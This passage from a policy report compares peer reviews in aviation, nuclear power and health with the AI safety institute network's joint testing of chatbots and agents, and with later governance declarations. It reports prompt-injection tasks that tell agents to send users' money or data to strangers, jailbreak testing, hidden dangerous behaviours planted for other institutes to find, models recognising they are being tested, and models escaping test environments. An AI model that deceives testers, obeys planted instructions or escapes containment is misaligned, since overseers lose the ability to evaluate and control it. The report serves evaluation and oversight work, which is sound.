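Flying has become far safer over the same period. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from 1975 to 1999 while traffic grew. That calculation assumes flying would, without the audits, have stopped getting safer in 1999, although aircraft technology would surely have kept improving. ICAO itself partly credits technology and other safety measures.

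Audit scores correlate with accident rates, according to an earlier ICAO report quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. That is better evidence than the chart, but wealth complicates it, as it does in health. Rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as better regulators.

Nuclear operators also review one another. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Their review teams are mostly people who run other plants. The teams typically spend about two weeks on site, watching staff operate and maintain the reactor, and give their findings to the managers in confidence. In the United States, a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

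American plants improved a great deal in the following decades. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. The reviews probably helped, but federal regulation became stricter over the same years, competitive electricity markets rewarded plants that ran reliably, and some of the worst plants closed.

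Good everyday performance doesn't rule out a serious hidden fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Federal regulators had considered the plant a good performer. Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

### Why some reviews track safety better

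| Review | What reviewers mainly examine | Small failures to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| WHO evaluations | Plans, laboratories and staffing | Many local outbreaks, but few pandemics |
| IMF in Ireland | Statistics and talks with officials | Few during the boom |
| IAEA in Japan, 2007 | The regulator | Plant incidents, but not large tsunamis |
| ICAO audits | Laws, records and how officials apply them | Frequent incidents, some crashes |
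| Nuclear operators' reviews | People at work in the plant | Equipment faults and shutdowns |

The best explanation for the difference is how often minor faults occur. Pilots and plant operators see them all the time, so they can find out within months whether a new procedure helps, and reviewers can see whether a country or plant is improving. The WHO evaluations are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same scores that tracked deaths from familiar diseases failed to predict deaths from a new one. The method, reviewers and countries were the same, but the world had less experience with the new disease.

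Access also matters, because someone who watches a shift at work may notice that an operator skips a step, which no document would reveal. The IAEA's 2016 team wanted this kind of access, with inspectors able to go anywhere. But access helps only if reviewers look in the right place, as the visits to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa show.

I find the argument about expertise weaker, at least as an explanation of these cases. Plant operators can spot bad habits that a diplomat would miss, but the reviewers in the failures often had the right training. Economists reviewed Ireland's economy, and nuclear experts reviewed Japan's regulator. The experts in Japan even gave good advice, some of which the government ignored.

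### Which outcomes could show that AI oversight works?

The AI outcomes people fear most are the least useful for judging a country. Suppose a country with weak oversight has a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and good oversight halves that. Watching ten countries for five years gives 50 country-years of evidence. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 61% (0.99^50) if oversight is weak everywhere and about 78% (0.995^50) if it is good everywhere. Five years without a catastrophe are only about 1.3 times as likely with good oversight as with weak oversight, so they would be very weak evidence that oversight is good.

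We could learn more from small incidents. If a country normally has 20 a year, the chance of having 10 or fewer by luck alone is about 1%, so a halving would be noticeable within a year if someone counted the incidents properly.

Counting incidents properly is hard, as it was with COVID-19. A country that requires companies to report incidents will seem to have more than one that doesn't. Researchers can partly correct for this by checking how many incidents first came to light elsewhere, as Crippa and colleagues did with bribery cases. Reviewers could ask what share of a country's serious incidents its authorities knew about before journalists, foreign governments or victims did, and how long the public then waited to hear about each one.

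The accuracy of an institute's forecasts is another outcome that reviewers could check quickly. Before a model's release, an institute could write down what it thinks the model can do and how hard its safeguards would be to get past. A few months later, many thousands of people will have used the model, and some will have tried hard to misuse it. Reviewers could then compare the forecast with what happened. If an institute is often wrong about small things, its judgment about large ones probably shouldn't reassure anyone. The institute would also learn of its mistakes in time to correct them for the next model.

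Institutes could also test one another with planted faults. One institute would train a model to hide a dangerous behaviour, and the others would try to find it without knowing what it was. This would produce frequent failures, which real life may not. It would test an institute's methods but not its government's response. Reviewers would still have to follow real findings, as in Phase 3 of the bribery reviews, and record how long the company took to fix each problem and whether it released the model anyway. Aviation's low scores for fixing known problems suggest that many countries would do badly at getting these problems fixed.

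A high pass rate would be a misleading measure of safety, because it could mean either safe models or easy tests. Reviewers also need access to the models, which in Britain still depends on the companies. Bengio and colleagues warn that even direct testing is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Other harms would show up too late. If people gradually came to depend on AI systems that they could no longer oversee, each year might look fine, as Irish banks' accounts did in 2006. An IMF-style review that relied on current performance would miss the problem. Reviewers would have to ask what else would fail if the systems did, and insist on discussing scenarios that the government would rather not consider.

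Reviewers would also have to be cautious about what they conclude from good results on small incidents. A country could become very good at catching the failures that AI agents already cause, such as breaking into other companies' systems, and still be unprepared for a model that behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

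## What has the network of AI safety institutes agreed on?

An AI safety institute can check another's forecasts, or look for faults another has planted in a model, only if their testing methods are comparable. Ten governments have worked on making their methods comparable through the Network since 2024. They have agreed on a fair amount about how to test AI models, but almost nothing about what should happen after a bad result.

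### Who belongs and what they promised

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the Network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same ten are members today. The American institute chaired the Network first, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it. In December 2025, the members gave the Network its present name and narrowed its focus to measurement, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

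Neither China nor India, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, has ever belonged to the network. Any institute can still test the many Chinese models that are open-weight. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions that the American institute has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's absence matters more for unreleased models and for incidents that only Chinese authorities know about.

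At the launch, the members issued a *Mission Statement* (2024) with four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They planned to share their most relevant research, run joint tests, exchange results from their own evaluations and develop shared ways of interpreting tests. Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute can decide how much to share. No member promised to obtain access to a model, set a common pass mark or explain a decision to the other members. The statement also has no standard for judging governments, which Pagani thought a peer review needs. The Network doesn't review its members, though some people have proposed that it should.

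### Three institutes, one model, three scores

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks to see whether they would get the same scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this didn't matter for comparing the institutes' results.

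| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In maths, all three teams asked the model to reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams met weekly, shared their code and read one another's transcripts until they found the cause, which was differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score then almost matched the American one. Without the other two teams, Singapore might never have noticed that its score was too low.

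The reading scores differed because the teams made different choices. The American team asked the model to reason first, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The others used basic instructions, and the British team gave no examples. None of these scores is wrong. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what someone gets from a simple request. But if a government had required a score of 80, the model would have passed on the American result and failed on the British and Singaporean ones. Debugging can't remove this difference, so the institutes would have to agree on what they are trying to measure.

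### Safeguards in ten languages

In the pilot, the American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer and relied on them in their next exercise.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the joint testing exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. About 700 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual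 property violations and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the main tests. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models mostly did a little worse in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of their English results. On privacy, both did worse in English than in some other languages. They did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

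The AI judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often gave too much weight to a warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

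Legal differences also caused problems. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that one copyright prompt concerned *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was no longer a valid test of misuse there. Institutes using identical prompts may therefore need different marking schemes where their laws differ.

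### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The Network's largest exercise so far tested AI agents, and the members published its first results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they cared less about the scores than about learning how to test agents well. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

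Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A had private weights and was larger than Model B, which was open-weight. The agents' tools were simulated, so they couldn't do any real damage. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, France supplied others from an existing benchmark, and most participants translated tasks and marked answers in their own languages.

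Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless requests with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent had to use. For example, an agent might open a file for the user and have to ignore an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

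Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than in the earlier exercise on chatbots, where the best reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

But an agent could also fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless job or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. So the pass rate combined safety with competence. The Canadian team found that agents were often harder to hijack with planted instructions in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were not competent enough in Farsi to carry the instructions out. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The French team recommended a separate pass rate for each type of task, which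 seems right because a government that saw only the overall rate could mistake incompetence for safety.

The exercise was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a gap of a few points between two languages could be due to chance. The participants ran each test only once.

Two AI judges marked the agents' behaviour, and people then marked it separately. The judges disagreed with people 23% and 28% of the time on average, more often than in the chatbot exercise. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Institutes can't have people read everything agents do, so unreliable judges seriously limit how much they can test.

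Some agents also seemed to realise that the situation wasn't real, which is the problem with testing that Bengio and colleagues warned about. When asked to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, one agent did so and described the task as an exercise.

Having learned from the language exercise, the institutes used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid swaying the human annotators.

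### Agents that hack

Britain led the strand on cybersecurity. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The testers gave two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or getting into a system. The agents had ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from the InterCode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench.

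The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else the testers varied. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode puzzles but about 10% of those in Cybench, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. A model's success rate on hacking tasks therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used.

After running a common baseline, each institute changed different settings, including the instructions, the tools, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Most changes made little difference. Higher temperatures hurt one model, but the published accounts disagree about which. The statistical analysis by Seah and colleagues shows Model E getting worse, while their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F. The analysis is more reliable because it also shows Model E's average InterCode score falling by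 about 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest. The summary that most officials will read therefore contains a mix-up.

Testers also have to limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, an agent can read and write. Model E hit the limit in 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped, because the agent kept repeating itself without making progress. Model F rarely ran out of tokens, partly because it gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts.

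Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file that anyone could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten times. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent might have found a way round them. Still, these faults are dangerous because they make a model look worse at hacking than it is.

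The participants concluded from the cyber strand that testers should try out settings on a few tasks before a full run, raise the token limit until extra tokens stop helping, and check that every task is solvable. These steps would help any institute that tests a new model in a hurry. But because the participants divided up the work, the exercise shows less than the pilot did about whether institutes working alone would reach the same score.

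### Where was the American institute?

The US institute helped lead the pilot but isn't listed as a participant in either the language exercise or the agent exercise, and there seems to be no public explanation. The change of government is an obvious possible reason. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and according to Axios, the institute went through significant changes at the start of his term. People expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up AI. But the members published the language exercise on 10 February, and they had probably done most of the translation and testing before Trump took office. The US institute may have stayed out from the start or withdrawn late.

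The US stayed in the Network. It sent a representative to the Vancouver meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, and the cyber strand used the American institute's version of Cybench. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary gave it the new task of writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. It may have had no staff to spare for shared projects during the reorganisation, but that is only a guess from the dates.

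By December 2025 it was active again and hosted the members in San Diego. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explained that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. Other governments presumably advocate for their own interests there too, though they rarely say so publicly.

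### Eight agreements and five open questions

After San Diego, the members published what they agreed on in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

| Point of agreement | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what they are testing for before they start |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Report methods and choices so that others can repeat the test |
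| A set-up that fits the purpose | Choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use |
| Quality assurance | Check transcripts for problems, even when resources are short |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation by itself, including how hard they pushed the model |
| Understandable findings | Write the main points for policymakers as well as specialists |
| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and imitate real conditions |
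| Languages and cultures | Check whether safeguards work outside English |

Several of these points match problems that the exercises had exposed. The pilot's reading scores show why testers must choose whether to measure best or ordinary performance, and the faulty puzzles show why someone should read transcripts. Few, if any, institutes would object to any of the eight points, since none requires a government to do anything its companies would dislike.

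The members and the companies they consulted had not settled several harder questions. One was whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Others were what to test first on a limited budget, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. They also had not settled what to publish, because a detailed method can help other scientists check a result but can also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

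Individual members have since offered their own answers, which the others haven't adopted. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France recommended starting with light tests that could change a decision. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons.

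### The guidance of July 2026

The Network finished its first best practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It covers tests marked by software, often another AI model.

An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, then chooses existing benchmarks that fit. Evaluators should avoid benchmarks on which all the best models already score about the same, and consider whether a model might have seen the questions during training.

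Then they adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose requires, a step the guidance calls capability elicitation. They mustn't do this on the questions they will use for the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to see how the model behaves, 150 to improve the prompts, and the last 45 for a single final test. Someone who tunes on all 200 will get prompts that suit those particular questions, and the score will overstate how well the model does on new ones.

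During the test, evaluators should run each question several times, compare the automated marks with human ones on a representative sample, and keep complete logs. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding a solution file left in the test environment. If the scores differ greatly from those the developer reported, evaluators should investigate, because their copy of the model may be faulty.

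Much of this builds on *NIST AI 800-2*, the American institute's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The Network took three design principles from it, that tests should allow comparison, resemble real use and control costs, and refers readers to it for more detail at almost every stage. The Network also gives fuller advice on capability elicitation, using work by the British institute, cites a Singaporean starter kit, and recommends Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot. The three institutes that ran the pilot therefore supplied most of the material. They have a lot of experience, so this needn't mean that they overrode other members, but it fits the matching game, in which the countries that others most need to match tend to set the method.

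According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much the model would help a person do something dangerous. Tests of these bear most directly on the risks of frontier models. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, though the members had named shared interpretation as an aim in 2024. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

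### Partnerships between two countries

Some institutes also cooperate in pairs, which makes it easier to share secrets. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to it, so the Network as a whole couldn't use that route.

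The two governments will also work on standards that each could recognise. That might eventually lead to mutual recognition, in which a British test would count in Canada, but the announcement doesn't include it. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership wouldn't protect either country from another request like the White House's in September.

### Methods and rules

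The Network has done more on methods than on the other three levels of convergence. On goals, its members share an interest in reliable measurement, which is narrower than the wish to minimise harm they expressed in 2024. They have hardly started on rules.

| The Network has worked on | Each government still decides |
|---|---|
| How to choose a benchmark | Which models companies must submit |
| How to bring out a model's full ability | How long before release the test takes place |
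| How to check an automated judge | What score is too dangerous |
| What to record and report | Who can delay or stop a release |

If the institutes in Brussels, London and Washington followed the same guidance and got the same alarming score, the consequences would differ. The AI Office could eventually restrict the model, while the British institute could only tell ministers and the company. In the United States, nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though the White House has other ways to press a company.

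Shared methods might still make it easier to agree on rules. As the pilot showed, a common threshold makes no sense until the institutes can get the same score from the same model. The guidance also has one link to existing law, noting that the EU's Code of Practice requires tests of general-purpose models to be valid and reproducible. If the AI Office treated the Network's guidance as a good way to meet that requirement, companies would have a legal reason to follow it, but nothing suggests that the Office has done so.

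It is hard to show that any member tests differently because of the Network. The clearest examples of changes come from the exercises themselves, such as Singapore's corrected maths score and the extra judge for agents. Several institutes use Inspect, but they might have done so anyway. The US seems to have influenced the Network more than the Network has influenced it, since NIST stresses that the February agreement reflects CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance. No member appears to have announced a change to its domestic testing because of the agreement or the July document. The members wrote their guidance for outside evaluators and did not promise to follow it themselves, and nobody checks whether they do.

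It may also be too early to expect much, only five months after the document came out. Comparing the evaluations that institutes published before and after July 2026 could show whether practice is converging. It would be if more institutes had begun to keep the final questions separate, give margins of error and report faults in the test environment. That wouldn't prove the Network was the cause, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes were already recommending much of this.

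The Network has no way to tell whether its work has made models safer. After the language exercise, Vij and colleagues advised developers to train and test their models with material written in other languages, and noted that jailbreaking remained a common weakness outside English. The obvious check would be to run the same prompts on the developers' next models, but the agent exercise used different models and tasks, so it can't show whether anyone took the advice.

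## Does anyone review how countries govern AI?

The Network compares how its members test AI models, but nobody in it examines what a member government does with the results. Several other international bodies deal with national AI policy more directly. Some publish reports on individual countries, and one is backed by a binding treaty.

How close each body comes to a peer review depends on whom it examines, against what standard, who does the examining, whether the result is public and what happens afterwards. The descriptions here are based on the bodies' founding texts, and practice may have changed since governments adopted them.

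### Reviews of single countries

The OECD is the obvious candidate to review how countries govern AI, since it already reviews how they handle foreign aid, bribery and economic policy. It adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, by which time 47 governments, counting the EU, had accepted them. One principle is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. A government can accept this principle without deciding who will test for such risks or who can order a shutdown.

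An OECD committee follows how governments apply the principles, and the staff keep an online database of more than a thousand national AI policies. The committee reports on the members as a group and does not question them individually. The 2024 text asks for the next full report within five years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes. A database entry shows that a policy exists but not whether anyone carries it out, which was also Pollitt's complaint about the OECD's asterisks.

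The OECD also reviews individual countries' AI policies, including those of Germany and Egypt in 2024. These reviews come closer to a peer review, because they assess one government and end in published recommendations. But OECD staff do most of the work, and they mainly assess how well a country develops and uses AI. The German review covered areas such as research, skills, computing power and AI in health care. A country could therefore do well in such a review without having the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

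UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a similar tool for a different standard, the recommendation on the ethics of AI that its members adopted in 2021. A government can ask for a "readiness assessment" of how well prepared it is to follow the recommendation. A national expert works with UNESCO staff and local officials to complete a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society, education, economy and technology. UNESCO usually publishes the resulting report, which includes recommendations, and may help the government act on them.

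Dozens of countries have taken part, including many poorer ones that no other AI review had reached. Like the WHO's evaluations, these assessments look mostly at whether laws and institutions exist. They were not designed to assess whether a government could handle a bad test result from a frontier model, and most of the countries that volunteer have no company that makes one. The United States will not take part because it announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

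### A treaty and a board

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. It binds only those that ratify it, and to enter into force it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

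Each state that joins must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to apply the convention, first within two years and then periodically. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations. It also decides the format of the reports and how to handle them, so it could choose to send examiners to each country. The Council of Europe has done this in other fields. Its anti-corruption group, GRECO, sends teams from other member states to question officials, and its anti-money-laundering committee, MONEYVAL, is one of FATF's regional bodies.

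Even a strict version of this review would miss much of what matters for frontier models. The standard is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that helps someone make a weapon threatens all three, but the convention has no rules on testing such a model. States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also largely leaves out research and development, the stage at which the OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments in 2026.

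In the EU, one official from each member state sits on the AI Board, which the AI Act created to help the Commission and national authorities apply the law consistently. The officials share expertise, issue opinions and try to align national practices. The Act also has a small element of peer review. Every two years, each government must report how much money and staff its national AI authorities have and assess whether that is enough. The Commission passes these reports to the Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations.

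Under the EU AI Act, national authorities mostly supervise uses of AI such as systems that sort job applicants, while the Commission, through its AI Office, has the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The members of the European AI Board therefore review one another on subjects that hardly include frontier models. They can advise the AI Office on frontier models but don't examine it against any standard. The AI Office also acts as the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, which makes it awkward for the Board to ask why the Office is short of staff.

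### Company reports and scientific panels

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023, covers the most advanced models. Its code of conduct asks developers to look for risks before and after release, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for it, in which companies answer a common questionnaire on how they do these things. The first reports, from about twenty organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, appeared that April.

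The OECD publishes the companies' answers, so anyone can compare them and critics can quote what a company claims to do. But the answers are self-reported. Nobody visits the companies or checks what they say, and the OECD doesn't score the answers. Although the framework has no questions for governments, a review of governments could use the reports as background, for instance by asking a ministry whether it had ever followed up a company's claim.

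In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence for governments, without telling them what to do. All UN members can discuss the summary at the Dialogue, which is planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. The Dialogue includes China and the many countries that have no seat in the Network, the G7 or the OECD, but it has no procedure for reviewing how any of them governs AI.

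The UN can run peer reviews when its members want them. Since 2008, the Human Rights Council has reviewed the human rights record of every UN member, with other governments asking the questions. Terman and Voeten's finding about criticism from strategic partners comes from those sessions. Governments could raise AI there, but only as a human rights issue.

### Is any of this a peer review of frontier AI rules?

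| Body | Whom it examines | Standard | Who examines | Published? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, as a group | The principles | A committee and OECD staff | Yes | A new report some years later |
| OECD country reviews | One government at a time | OECD principles and the country's own aims | Mainly OECD staff | Yes | Recommendations |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | The 2023 code of conduct | Nobody, since companies report on themselves | Yes | Updated reports |
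| UNESCO readiness assessments | Governments that volunteer | The 2021 ethics recommendation | A national expert and UNESCO staff | Usually | Recommendations and some help |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | The convention | The other parties | Up to the parties | Recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody | None | Nobody | Summary of the discussion | The next Dialogue |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody, since it assesses evidence | Scientific evidence | 40 experts | Yes | Debate at the Dialogue |
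| EU AI Board | National AI authorities, on money and staff | The AI Act | Officials of other member states | The Act doesn't require it | Recommendations |

None of the bodies in the table, at least as governments set them up, carries out a peer review of national rules for frontier models, because none has examiners from other countries assess a named government against an agreed standard for those models. Allies may also question one another in private, as Britain and Canada presumably do in their partnership, but those talks have no agreed standard and produce no report that outsiders can quote.

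Each partial exception falls short in a different way. The OECD's country reviews examine one government in public, but they don't cover AI safety. The Council of Europe's conference could bring in foreign examiners, but its standard was written to address risks other than those from frontier models. In the EU, officials from 27 countries discuss a law that covers frontier models, but the Commission enforces that part of the law, and the officials don't review the Commission.

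The closest examinations of national rules for frontier models have come from inside the countries concerned. The Commons committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the Australian inquiry did a similar review after the healthcare breach. Both could call witnesses and drew plenty of public attention. But each parliament chooses its own standard for judging its government, so nobody can tell from the two reports whether Britain or Australia is further behind.

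An agreed standard is the main thing missing. The declarations of autumn 2026 matter here mostly because they might supply it.

### Chapel Hill in September

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September under the American presidency. The G20's members are the EU, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States and China. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), all the members backed the "Carolina Principles", which favour existing regulators over new AI bodies and prefer rules aimed at demonstrated harms to rules aimed at hypothetical ones. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, pointed to the dangers that rogue models had exposed and said it was hard for so many countries to agree.

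Taken literally, a preference for demonstrated harms leaves little for a safety review to do until after an accident, because the main purpose of testing an unreleased model is to find harms that nobody has demonstrated yet.

The ministers also announced an AI Prosperity Compact, which is about jobs. Companies, universities and research institutions that sign it pledge to invest in training for workers "on a voluntary basis" (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). The ministers set out nine related aims, the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives, such as apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools. The eighth encourages members to share information voluntarily on training and on good practice in adopting AI. That is the only exchange between governments in either document, and it doesn't cover testing, incidents or frontier models.

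Less than three weeks later, on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a very different text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the leaders of G20 members Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

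Such an institution could run peer reviews or something stronger, but the signatories only called for governments to explore it. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign.

### What governments promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 people attended, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments and companies signed the same text. The text goes by several names, including the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. The fullest copy, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes commitments on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing.

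The signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would use common technical standards and tools, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable, but they give it no new task, money or deadline.

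The signatories' firmest promise is to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments. This goes further than the Network had in February, when its members still hadn't settled what to publish or how flexible a standard template should be. If governments keep the promise, outsiders could see when two institutes found the same fault and only one government acted on it, which raises the chance of exposure in the strictness game. But each signatory would presumably decide which of its own findings are sensitive, and the worst results are the most likely to be withheld on those grounds.

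The language on incidents is weaker. Signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, but in the details they only recognise "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements". They aim to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information on serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Five of the countries in Paris had called for shared reporting of serious incidents seven weeks earlier. The Paris text may be weaker because companies signed it, whereas they did not sign the September one.

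Companies also promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to put in place ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic signed these commitments. Existing practice in Britain had allowed it to decline twice in a month to submit a model, and nothing in the wording would stop it from declining again.

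Everyone also committed to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This is a serious duty where such standards exist, but it requires nothing in countries without them, and the declaration doesn't oblige governments to write any.

The Paris text has no timetable or secretariat, and nobody is responsible for reporting whether signatories keep their promises. Scott (2026) pointed out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained it lacked teeth.

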